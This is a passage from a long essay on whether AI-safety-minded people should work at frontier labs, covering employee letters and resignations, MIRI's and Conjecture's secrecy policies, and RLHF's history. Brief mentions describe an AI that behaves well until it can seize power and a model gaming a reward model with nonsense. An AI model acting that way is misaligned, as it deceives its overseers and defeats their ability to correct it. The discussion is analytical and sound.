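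Alexander's own account of the history weakens this argument. He thought the founding of OpenAI had probably started a race with DeepMind, and that Anthropic would probably go wrong sooner or later too. If so, each company founded out of concern for safety became one more competitor, and the friendly relations he wanted to preserve helped produce the race. It has also become harder to tell which companies care about catastrophic risk. In its 2024 guidance, 80,000 Hours singled out Meta as the leading company that had not expressed concern about it. Two years later, Meta's chief scientist signed a public letter about slowing AI down.

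A commenter on *I Would Have Solved Alignment* used the oil comparison to make the opposite point. Suppose somebody worried about the climate takes a job at Shell to argue for renewable energy. Critics of this approach say that carbon capture research helps oil companies win public approval and money for new drilling, and the commenter thought safety departments might do the same for AI companies. The commenter knew of no strong evidence either way.

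### Who would be left to build it

According to the October 2023 essay, people who take the danger seriously were on course to build the first AGI, and would do so with "utmost caution". If they all left, people who don't take it seriously would build it instead. Alignment research would also shrink, because companies that worry about AI hire alignment researchers, and the field already had more qualified people than jobs. The remaining researchers would have less computing power, knowledge of how capabilities work is done and access to the newest models, and the people building AGI would have little interest in their results.

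Another commenter pointed out that once a solution exists, somebody also has to get every frontier company to adopt it, and was sure that a few people in Berkeley or London who avoided talking to anyone could not do that.

Byrnes agreed that departures would leave fewer worried people at AI companies, but said the companies would presumably also make less progress. He doubted that alignment research depends on the latest models. Another commenter thought that the best alignment work is theoretical, so little would be lost by leaving the companies. They suggested that safety-minded companies stop advancing capabilities but keep employing capabilities researchers, so that nobody else could hire them.

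Safety research has since become harder to do without the AI companies. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that these companies, rather than universities, increasingly do the research. That strengthens the case for joining one, but each researcher who joins is one fewer outsider able to check the company's claims.

A company can employ safety researchers without listening to them. In 2024 several senior members of OpenAI's "superalignment" team resigned over a lack of support. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20 per cent of its computing power but reportedly did not deliver it. OpenAI then dissolved the team. The researchers who resigned had held the kind of job the essay argues for protecting, and they concluded that they could not do it properly.

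### Whom the public believes

The essay argues that credibility matters because people outside the alignment community see "capabilities research" as simply AI research, and look to its leading figures to learn whether the danger is real. When the Center for AI Safety published its 2023 statement on extinction risk, it listed famous AI builders at the top of the signatories, ahead of Yudkowsky. If worried people stay out of the field, the essay argues, the next generation of experts will tell governments that no pause is needed.

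One reply to *I Would Have Solved Alignment* called this "at least somewhat backwards". The commenter wrote that people whose pay depends on building AGI look less trustworthy, and that the professors Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio get much of their authority from not working at a leading company. The author answered that Russell and Bengio are respected for their published AI research, which the norm also discourages, so there will be fewer professors like them.

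The commenter replied that, as far as he could tell, Russell had become concerned after reading Bostrom and Yudkowsky, though he knew less about Bengio. He thought open talk about the harm done by cutting-edge systems had drawn such people in, and that a movement that refused to hold anyone responsible would have been much less likely to persuade Russell. Russell is one of the harshest critics of dangerous research.

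Russell and Bengio could not have spoken with the same authority without careers in AI research, but they did not need jobs at a frontier company. Credibility is therefore a good reason for a worried student to do a doctorate in machine learning, but a much weaker reason to train models for OpenAI.

Another commenter thought the essay treated expert opinion as too fixed. If many talented people decide working on AI capabilities is wrong, their decision changes what experts believe. They can also build a reputation elsewhere, for example in policy or by founding a company in another field. But a refusal can change opinion only if others know about it, and most people who decide against a job never announce it.

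### The employees' letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories wanted the means to slow AI down if that ever becomes necessary, as Fortune (2026) described it, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

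The essay's author expected that worried people would be unable to give this kind of warning if they withdrew. Mowshowitz, who had told people not to take many of these jobs, called it the most important open letter in years. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* he said it noticeably raised his hope of survival, partly because it showed how much support such a letter could get. He can consistently welcome a warning from people whose jobs he disapproves of, but he also concedes that they can do something outsiders cannot.

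The letter is poor evidence that employees can change what their companies do. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, so their staff were not defying them by signing. The request was also addressed to governments, and Axios reported that the signatories accept that slowing down alone would be too damaging for any company.

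It is also unclear how many of them took their jobs because they were worried about AI. The norm could not have kept out anyone who became worried after joining, because that person would have ignored advice aimed at worried people. The letter also had not persuaded the White House by October, when NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026) reported that President Trump had dismissed the need for any slowdown.

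A 2024 letter had far fewer signatories but was more confrontational. The Hill reported that 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, six anonymous, complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone but the companies. Until May of that year, OpenAI had used financial incentives to get departing staff to promise not to criticise it. It stopped after a public outcry, according to 80,000 Hours.

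### Resignations

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving the industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage that gives a model its basic knowledge and abilities. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that he thought their safety work was inadequate to the pressure on it, though he did not call it fake.

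Coxon also described why his colleagues stay. According to Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, which printed his posts in Turkish, he said that many people at OpenAI have never really taken in the risks. He said people at Anthropic understand the risks well, but expect nobody else to behave responsibly and conclude that they must get there first. Coxon called this reasoning, which is close to the essay's argument for staying, an arrogant gamble. He thought accepting the race requires extraordinary confidence that no better course is available, and he urged researchers to use the moment to demand different conditions.

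Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Stanciuc reports that Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. His reply shows that an employee can say alarming things about his company and keep his job, at least for now. It also casts doubt on the essay's assumption that worried builders will be careful enough, since the person responsible for the work says there is no plan yet.

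Coxon's post drew more than 115 million views. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk surged in the following days, and that company heads calling for a slowdown increased it further. People listened to Coxon because he had done the work that Mowshowitz tells people never to do. He had also given up money by resigning. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports that he left two months before he would have received any Anthropic stock, although he still holds equity in OpenAI.

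Planning a career around this example would be a mistake. Coxon spent three years making models more capable, and nobody can say how the effect of that work compares with the effect of the attention he later won. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead, so he was offering a judgement about the race rather than inside evidence of wrongdoing. He also acknowledged that his leaving would not slow the race by itself. Most resignations get far less notice. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, had left in February, warning that the world was in "peril".

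Alex Turner, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, objected to a Pentagon contract that he said had no binding limits on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and he tried to change the company's policy. NDTV reports that he gathered more than 250 employees behind a petition and sent DeepMind's leaders a 25-page alternative. Google says it still opposes mass surveillance, and autonomous weapons without proper human oversight, but Turner thinks those commitments aren't binding. He announced his resignation in July. In October he said that OpenAI and Anthropic should each slow down on their own, and that the United States and China would have to coordinate. His attempt to influence the company from inside fairly clearly failed, but it concerned military contracts, so it is weak evidence about whether staff could get a company to delay a model.

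David Robinson left OpenAI around the beginning of October. He had led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with each major model, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, describes him as the leader of transparency work on the company's safety team. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that companies aren't being "nearly careful enough" and that new rules won't be enough without a change of culture. Mowshowitz adds that Robinson isn't even especially worried about extinction.

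Robinson had the sort of job that both Mowshowitz and 80,000 Hours consider defensible, and it let him give the public useful information. Mowshowitz thought the report on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest major model, was full of warnings for anyone willing to notice them. OpenAI released the model anyway. In the same post, Mowshowitz mentions that OpenAI had just fired three safety researchers, but being fired is different from resigning on grounds of conscience, and one can infer little about the researchers' influence without knowing why they were fired.

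Wiblin, who had no strong view on these jobs in 2024, now wants employees to object loudly and sometimes to quit in public. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* he argues that such pressure has achieved a lot with modest effort. He says many employees want to do the right thing, and the companies fear that staff will decide the companies are "the bad guys", which would make it harder to hire and keep people. He also complains that Anthropic, evidently undeterred by its worried employees, had been circulating a draft federal bill that would let the government halt a model's training only by going to a single court, and for only 45 days at a time.

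If Wiblin is right about hiring, people who turn these jobs down also have some influence over the companies, which the October 2023 essay omits when it discusses what withdrawal achieves. An engineer who declines an offer from OpenAI and explains why gives the company a small reason to behave better, but one who never applies doesn't, because the company doesn't know it has lost anyone.

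## Research organisations that kept their alignment work secret

Someone who avoids the AI companies can still do alignment research at an independent organisation, but that organisation has to decide what to publish. In November 2018 MIRI, where Soares was executive director, announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the institute unless somebody explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety. *2018 AI Safety Literature Review* describes MIRI as the largest group working purely on existential risk from AI, so the policy kept a good deal of alignment research from the public.

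### Why MIRI stopped publishing

The secret research had begun the year before. Most modern AI systems learn by gradient descent, which adjusts the numbers inside a neural network a little at a time to reduce its errors. This works very well, but the resulting systems are hard to understand. In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) said that MIRI was looking for entirely new foundations that would be as broadly useful as gradient descent, but transparent and easier to align from the start. Staff wrote software to test their intuitions, much of it in Haskell. Following the new rule, Soares gave almost no technical detail.

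Soares called the larger aim "deconfusion", meaning becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. Even the best mathematicians of 1700 had muddled ideas about infinity, but a student today can avoid the muddle by learning concepts later mathematicians worked out. He thought everyone's ideas about how to aim a powerful AI at a goal were still muddled in this way.

Soares feared that clearer concepts might also make AI more capable. MIRI's results might resemble interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds instead of single numbers. It tracks errors but makes no computation faster, so publishing results like it could not speed up AI. Or they might resemble probability theory, which can't recognise a picture of a cat by itself but was central to discovering the machine learning methods that can. Soares thought it very hard to know which ideas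 might follow from an insight five or ten years later. He conceded that the danger is smaller if AGI is near, because MIRI's ideas would then have little time to influence it, but he did not want a policy that was safe only in that case.

The fear also hindered the researchers' thinking. Soares wrote that he and his colleagues shied away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet thought through, and that these might include most of the deep insights they were looking for. When MIRI held closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside, people reported thinking more freely. The same anxiety had held back the newcomer of April 2023, and MIRI's remedy was to let people have ideas first and decide later whether to release them. The evidence that this worked comes from the researchers' own accounts of their thinking, including Soares's.

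Soares also thought outsiders would get little from half-finished work. Most scientists never had to read Michael Faraday's laboratory notes on electromagnetism, because James Clerk Maxwell later condensed them into a few equations. Even people who had read MIRI's papers often misunderstood the motivation behind the work. The same results could be useless to other researchers at first and dangerous later, if an idea takes years to become useful for anything.

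He expected that under the policy MIRI would find it harder to recruit researchers and raise money, would get less feedback from people elsewhere, and would have to spend effort on keeping secrets. He still predicted "a significant net speed-up" in MIRI's research.

### Working under the rule

Secrecy at MIRI also separated colleagues from each other, by one account even before the announcement. Jessica Taylor, a researcher there from 2015 to 2017, writes in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* that she and others were told not to ask what their colleagues were working on, because somebody with a secret project might have to reveal that it existed. They were supposed to talk to an executive, who could connect people working on similar things. Her account is personal and disputed. In *Experimental Two-Axis Voting*, her former employer replied to a later post of hers, calling many of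 her claims "rooted in truth, but weirdly distorted", and said the same of the earlier post.

The best-known criticism of the policy is that MIRI was "overly cautious with infosec" (information security). The October 2023 essay quotes this without naming the speaker, Thomas Kwa. Kwa worked on a MIRI project from September 2022 to September 2023 and described it in a dialogue, Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon (2023), *Thomas Kwa’s MIRI research experience*. According to METR's staff page, *Thomas Kwa*, he later did interpretability research and joined METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do.

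Kwa belonged to a small team, most of them with little research experience, whom Soares mentored for about one week in six. They needed Soares's approval to share anything he told them, but could share their own ideas freely. They couldn't tell his ideas from their own, because the purpose of the project was to absorb his way of thinking. Before sharing an idea, they would have needed a long conversation about which other ideas it came from, and Kwa says this strongly discouraged them from sharing anything.

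Soares also kept most of his detailed models of the problem from the team, because he thought these models were close to capabilities insights. According to Kwa, Soares reasoned that good researchers could manage without them, and that the team's chance of success was too small to justify the risk. Kwa thought the project would probably have gone better with full access, but wasn't sure.

As Kwa understood it, the policy rested on the belief that Soares and Yudkowsky had a way of thinking that was good for both alignment and capabilities. If MIRI's staff talked to other alignment researchers, this way of thinking would spread through that community to OpenAI and speed up capabilities work there. Kwa thought the team had too little evidence to believe this. He also doubted that they would produce a breakthrough all at once, so he thought they could have worked openly until their results became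 impressive and then gone private. That plan is sensible if researchers can recognise a dangerous result when they have one, but Soares had based the 2018 policy partly on the belief that they can't.

Other members of the team were less critical. Jeremy Gillen found the security requirements "basically reasonable" and said he had learned more in six months than in any other part of his life, though he agreed that the project had failed to solve any part of alignment. Peter Barnett said his view fell between Gillen's and the more critical one. Soares, who had only skimmed the discussion, replied that he had been reluctant to give the team much of his attention and had agreed to the arrangement as a grudging compromise. The project is weak evidence about the effects of secrecy because the team also had little mentoring and experience.

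### What became of the programme

By the end of 2019, MIRI reported that its new research directions were progressing steadily but that the concrete results were disappointing. A year later, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He did not know whether to blame their execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory, but progress was too slow given how soon they thought AGI might arrive. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the work, and others moved on to different experiments.

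MIRI had not run into the predicted funding trouble. Donors had given about $6.4 million in 2020, and partly because of this support, MIRI decided not to hold a winter fundraiser. It also still published some research. Scott Garrabrant and Vanessa Kosoy released new mathematical theories of agency and reasoning, and Hubinger, then at MIRI, wrote openly about aligning the kinds of AI that companies were building. But MIRI warned that its public work was unrepresentative, and most of the rest remained secret by default.

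In 2018 Soares insisted that MIRI was doing research and leaving persuasion to others. By 2024, after several years of looking for a new direction, MIRI had made policy and communications its top focus, and it expected them to take priority over research from then on. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book warning the general public about superintelligence. MIRI was also appealing for donations that year.

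### Conjecture's infohazard policy

In 2022 the alignment start-up Conjecture published its rules on secrecy, the *Internal Infohazard Policy*. An "infohazard" is information that does harm by spreading, but the policy covers only information that could directly help somebody build AGI. The company gave each project one of three levels of secrecy.

| Level | Who may know | Who must agree to loosen it |
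|---|---|---|
| Secret | People on a written list, including the infohazard coordinator | Every member of the project and the coordinator |
| Private | Named groups, such as Conjecture and another alignment organisation | Every member of the project and a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public | Anyone, though staff should use discretion | Nobody, since it is already public |

Connor Leahy, the chief executive, was the coordinator and had access to every secret and private project. He and the project's leader set its level of secrecy together at the start. Anyone could ask for a project to be secret, and Leahy had to give a reason if he refused. Conjecture was considering Yudkowsky, Christiano, Hubinger and the alignment researcher John Wentworth for the panel of outsiders. The company would dismiss anyone who leaked on purpose, including senior leaders. Leahy would judge whether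 a leak was deliberate, but if he was the suspect, the next person in line would decide.

Conjecture justified the restrictions with arithmetic. If each of 30 people has a 99 per cent chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do so is 0.99 to the power of 30, or 74 per cent. It falls to 21 per cent if each person is 95 per cent reliable, and to 4 per cent if each is 90 per cent reliable. Secrets shared with the whole company will therefore probably get out. The calculation makes the simplifying assumption that each person's discretion is independent of everyone else's, but the result is still a reason to tell even colleagues only what they need to know.

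Conjecture's policy is more open than MIRI's on paper, because some projects are public from the start. It may not differ much in practice, since Conjecture told staff to make a new project secret if it could "conceivably" lead to capabilities progress. Conjecture also let more people prevent publication, because any member of a project could block its release, whereas at MIRI somebody had to make a case for releasing a result.

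A commenter from Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, expected the rules to slow everything down, because decisions by consensus take a long time and consulting outsiders can turn days into months. The commenter also worried that Leahy would have nobody to discuss strategy with, since no one else would know all the secrets, and suggested giving a second person full access. Another reader noted that the restrictions on a secret become harder to relax as more people learn it, because all of them must agree. Conjecture planned to review the policy every quarter. A third reader asked for a progress report after six months, but recognised that a full one might reveal the secrets.

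### Arguments for silence

Tamsin Leake, an alignment researcher, urged people to stop posting ideas and results about AI in public and to share them only privately with alignment researchers they trust. She argued that helping alignment is not enough to justify publishing a result, because aligned superintelligence has to arrive before the unaligned kind. Capabilities researchers are far more numerous, have more money and equipment, and have an easier task, so she thought almost any published insight would help them more. She also suspected that alignment researchers need new ideas less, because people who take the danger seriously tend to think more clearly.

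She rejected the usual excuses, arguing that a new post can do harm by drawing attention to an idea that is already public, and that a small push in the wrong direction is still wrong. She admitted that alignment would be harder to solve if nobody published, but thought this better than the present situation because alignment needs more work done in sequence. When asked where people should share research privately, she said nothing suitable existed yet. She advised people to keep their ideas to themselves or, if that was too hard, to give up thinking about AI and do something else, such as play a video game.

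This argument has the same weakness as most arguments for individual withdrawal. If capabilities researchers are as numerous and well funded as Leake says, they will soon find most useful ideas on their own, so a withheld post delays them very little. The few alignment researchers would lose much more, because they have fewer colleagues who might make the same discovery.

Byrnes wrote in his comment on *I Would Have Solved Alignment* that an important idea can wait for somebody else to publish it if anyone building AGI would have to discover it anyway. This rule is easier to defend because it covers fewer ideas. If the idea is wrong, alignment researchers lose little by not hearing about it. The drawback is that most alignment researchers will start studying the idea only once capabilities researchers have it too, so the rule makes sense when the time gained before AGI matters more than an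 early start.

The rule does not obviously justify what MIRI did. MIRI wanted an alternative to gradient descent, and a company that can reach AGI with gradient descent doesn't need to find one. Others might never publish MIRI's ideas, so waiting for them to do so could mean keeping the ideas secret permanently. Byrnes declined to say whether MIRI was too cautious, because he did not know its secrets. He also questioned whether the secret work was alignment research, since an idea can be relevant to alignment without contributing to it.

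Once an idea is published, Byrnes feels free to discuss it, while Leake would still try to keep attention away from it. Conjecture took Leake's side, telling staff not to reveal even that the company was using a published technique to train networks faster. Soares has asked for less than either of them in interpretability, where he has encouraged researchers to keep their work private if it could significantly advance the frontier.

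### What secrecy cost

*We summarized the top info hazard articles* lists two general drawbacks of secrecy: a closed research culture stifles innovation, and workers who know only their own part lose sight of the overall goal. MIRI staff seem to have had the second problem. In the dialogue with Kwa, one interviewer had heard former employees complain that they had to build something without knowing its purpose, which made it hard to judge how it should work. Kwa had heard such complaints too, but his own team had a different problem, which was that it started almost from nothing.

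Secrecy also delayed criticism. Near the end of Kwa's project, the team talked to Buck Shlegeris, who had once recruited engineers for MIRI. He pointed out so many problems with the research that Kwa said he would have left earlier if he had heard them earlier. One problem was that the team's ideas were too similar to those of other computer scientists for the team to expect easy discoveries. This is the clearest evidence that secrecy did harm, because an outsider found in conversation what the team had missed for months. But the rules allowed the team to share their own ideas, so a determined member could have sought such criticism sooner.

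MIRI's loss of standing is harder to blame on the policy. A commenter on *I Would Have Solved Alignment* wrote that MIRI had been first in the field but no longer led the conversation, partly because it had published little of significance since the mid-2010s. If that date is right, the decline began before MIRI announced the policy in 2018. Another commenter thought MIRI had made a reasonable bet by putting research ahead of communication while it was optimistic about its approach. The bet looks worse now that the research has failed and MIRI depends on persuading people, which would be easier with a longer record of published work.

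### Whether alignment research needs capable models

In 2023, the interpretability researcher Nora Belrose drew a broader lesson from MIRI's record as part of a case against pausing AI. She argued that engineers never get a complex system exactly right the first time. They have to observe it, correct it and try again, and alignment researchers can do this only with capable systems. Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing that even resembled a general intelligence and relied on theory, philosophical argument and toy experiments. Belrose thought this work had taught them very little and may have misled them.

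She cited MIRI as evidence, saying it had admitted complete failure. This overstates what Soares wrote, since he was describing one programme, and some colleagues still had hope for the theory behind it. MIRI was also an odd example of armchair theory, because it described its work from 2017 to 2020 as "engineering-heavy", and its staff were running experiments, though not on neural networks. Her narrower point about having no capable system to study still holds.

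Belrose's second example was Russell's attempt to build AI that learns what people want by observing them. She considered it mostly irrelevant to modern AI, and Kwa agreed that the related work at Russell's centre in Berkeley "didn't go anywhere", even though the researchers there had moved quickly to ordinary computer science and experiments. Those researchers published their work, so if Belrose and Kwa are right, openness was not enough to save a research programme of that period, and that is a reason to hesitate before blaming MIRI's failure on secrecy.

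Kwa himself came to favour experiments. He pointed out that the great mathematician John von Neumann worked out from first principles that living things must transmit hereditary information digitally, but got no further. Biologists discovered the structure of DNA from X-ray images. Kwa thought the study of intelligence might progress in the same way, though he later directed readers to a comment that added important context to the example.

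Defenders of theory reply that theoretical work doesn't need a frontier model. One commenter on *I Would Have Solved Alignment* added that it is safer to err on the side of caution. In the commenter's view, if the theorists are wrong and people follow their advice, alignment experiments slow down, but capabilities slow down even more. If the theorists are right and people ignore them, AI advances faster for the sake of less useful research. This argument works if everyone halts, but when only a few worried people hold back, capabilities barely slow down and alignment loses a large share of its researchers.

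A stronger reply is that the hardest problems may not appear in current systems. In 2018 Soares suggested that some arise only when an AI is reasoning about the real world, which a Go program does not do. That example is now dated, because language models deal with a much wider range of subjects. Kwa's team worried about a more demanding case, in which an AI examines its own thinking and rebuilds its concepts or revises its values as a result. Kwa expects any superintelligence to be able to do this. He thought the full problem was out of reach for now, and hoped experiments might eventually show which forms of it matter in practice.

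Which research is worth doing therefore depends on how hard alignment is. Kwa imagined a graph with capabilities on one axis and progress in alignment on the other. Experiments on powerful models might advance both quickly, while theory advances alignment slowly and capabilities hardly at all. If alignment is fairly easy, the experiments will solve it before anyone reaches AGI, but if it is very hard, they will use up the time before AGI without solving it.

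MIRI's record can't show which of these is true, partly because nobody outside MIRI knows what the secret work contained. If none of it was useful for building AI, MIRI went without outside criticism for years for no benefit. If some of it was useful, the policy may have prevented some harm even though the research failed. Kwa assumed that his own team had no very dangerous secrets because it was stuck. That is a reasonable guess about a few junior researchers, but less so about the 2017 programme, since an idea can fail to make AI safe and still make it more capable. MIRI could let trusted outsiders read the old work under a promise of confidentiality, as Conjecture meant to do before making anything public. Those readers could at least say whether the work had been worth hiding.

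## Reinforcement learning from human feedback: an alignment method that made AI more useful

While MIRI was keeping its research private, alignment researchers at OpenAI were publishing work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way to train AI on people's judgements. RLHF later helped OpenAI turn its language models into ChatGPT, which drew enormous attention and money to AI. Critics cite RLHF as an example of alignment research that brought AGI closer. Christiano, who led much of the early work, agrees that his part brought AGI closer, but only by a few days.

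### How RLHF works

A language model starts by learning to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of writing, much of it from the internet. This gives the model a lot of knowledge but doesn't make it do what people ask. When OpenAI researchers asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it produced a list of further writing exercises. Nobody knows how to write a formula that scores answers for helpfulness, so developers use people's choices between answers to train a network to score them.

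People first look at several answers to the same prompt and say which is better, which they find easier than giving each answer a consistent mark. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. It takes a prompt *x* and an answer *y* and gives a single number, *r*(*x*, *y*). Whenever somebody preferred answer *a* to answer *b*, training tries to reduce this loss:

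loss = −log σ(*r*(*x*, *a*) − *r*(*x*, *b*))

Here σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which converts the gap between two scores into the probability that a person prefers *a*. If the reward model scores *a* two points above *b*, that probability is 88 per cent and the loss is 0.13. If it scores *b* two points higher, the probability is 12 per cent and the loss is 2.13, so training raises *a*'s score relative to *b*'s. Chess ratings are similar in that the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

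In the last stage, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody has to read these answers, so a limited number of human comparisons can guide a great deal of training. But the reward model is reliable only for answers like the ones people compared, and a language model that chases the score alone may find nonsense that scores well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

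*R*(*x*, *y*) = *r*(*x*, *y*) − β log(π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*))

In this formula, π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model in training gives answer *y*, π₀(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the original model gives it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that has become ten times as likely loses 2.3β points. The average of the logarithm over answers from the model in training is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

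### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

The method's modern form dates from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which applied it to simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and chose the better one. They gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of what the AI did, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Other researchers had been training AI on human ratings for years, but on much simpler tasks.

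The team, from OpenAI and DeepMind, included Shane Legg and Dario Amodei. They presented the method as a step towards addressing the worry that AI will pursue the wrong objectives. They also wrote that being able to train AI on goals nobody can specify precisely would "greatly expand the possible impact of deep RL". They evidently expected the method to make AI more useful as well as better aligned.

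*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to language, using a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). Training on 5,000 comparisons made the model continue a text in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and people preferred the results to the original model's at least 86 per cent of the time. The method worked less well for summaries. After 60,000 comparisons, the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source. The hired raters liked this, perhaps because some of them used copying as a quick check that a summary was accurate.

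A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, supervised their raters more closely and got much better summaries. Raters preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to human-written ones 61 per cent of the time. For a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate the human summaries, the figure was 43 per cent.

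OpenAI then applied the method to the requests its customers were sending to GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the resulting models, called InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote examples of good answers and ranked between four and nine of the models' answers to each prompt. The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85 per cent of the time.

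This improvement took little computing. Training the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a day's work at a thousand trillion operations per second), less than 2 per cent of the 3,640 used for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that RLHF did more to make a model useful to their customers than making it a hundred times larger, and that spending on alignment was a better investment than training bigger models. This is a good commercial argument for alignment research, and it is also why critics count this kind of alignment research as capabilities work.

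RLHF at first made InstructGPT slightly worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Researchers call such a loss an "alignment tax", and OpenAI removed most of it by mixing some ordinary text prediction back into the training. So RLHF added little of the knowledge or skill those tests measure, but it made the model's existing knowledge and skills much easier for people to use. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with the same method and released it in November 2022.

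### Christiano's defence

In January 2023, Christiano explained in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* why he had worked on RLHF and still thought he was right to do so. He believed that the simplest plausible way to align AI is for people, perhaps with help from AI, to judge a model's actions by their likely consequences and train it to act in ways they approve of. He expected simple versions of this to have problems, because people often can't tell what an action will lead to, and because an AI that behaves well until it has a chance to seize power might then act too fast for anyone to stop it.

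He wanted to work on remedies, such as having AI systems debate each other to help a human judge. But before 2017, most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought human judgements were too expensive to use for training AI at all, so they were not interested in the deeper problems. He worked on RLHF partly to remove that objection.

Christiano thought basic solutions had to come first because it is hard to make progress on harder problems without them. A researcher who warns that RLHF will fail in some subtle way won't convince many people if nobody has tried it, especially while existing models misbehave in much cruder ways. Building the system also tests the prediction. Much earlier alignment work made sense only if learning from human judgements required impossibly many of them, and once researchers knew that it didn't, they could turn to other problems. Christiano also worried that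 a community that avoided everything useful to AI companies might do no engineering at all, and would then struggle to implement any later solution.

In the comments, he conceded that he had expected debate and similar methods to start working on fairly small models, and that he was wrong by a factor of about a hundred. Most of the follow-up work did poorly even with GPT-3. He could have waited for someone else to build RLHF and spent the time on approaches that suit smaller models. This weakens his main argument, because the point of doing RLHF early was to start on the next step early.

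He still doubted that the work had done much harm. He thought developers could get nearly the same results by training models to imitate good answers, and that they would have adopted RLHF anyway once it became commercially important. Trying to slow AI by keeping it bad at doing what people want seemed to him like opposing tax code improvements so that taxes stay painful and voters turn against them. He also expected that avoiding RLHF would create an overhang, with slower progress now and more abrupt progress later.

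Long after publishing the post, Christiano added a footnote estimating how much he had sped up AI. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 put him among the hundred people who had done most to speed it up, but not among the top ten. He thought he had accelerated progress by "a few tenths of a percent" during those years and shortened timelines by a few days. These figures are consistent, since 0.3 per cent of four years is a little over four days. He calls both figures wild guesses, and he has more reason than anyone to hope the effect was small.

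In his reply to Conjecture, Christiano had valued a month of lost time at ten months of safety progress. At that rate, RLHF would have to have advanced the whole safety field by about six weeks to make up for four days of lost time. It may well have done so, since many later proposals build on it. But if his guess about timelines is ten times too low, RLHF would need to have produced more than a year of progress.

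### Habryka's ten billion dollars

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought RLHF had sped up AI much more. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of additional investment in AI capabilities, because it started an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He gave RLHF most of the credit because he saw it as the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

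Habryka said he had been arguing for two years that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling AI. He recalled Christiano answering that companies would already be working on it if it mattered that much to them. Habryka also pointed out that defenders of RLHF used to say the work might never happen without them, so they could hardly go on to say that it would have happened anyway. Christiano replied that he had always expected somebody to develop RLHF eventually, and that the benefit was having it sooner. But if the benefit comes from having RLHF sooner, so does the harm, and both depend on how much sooner.

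#### Imitation or reinforcement

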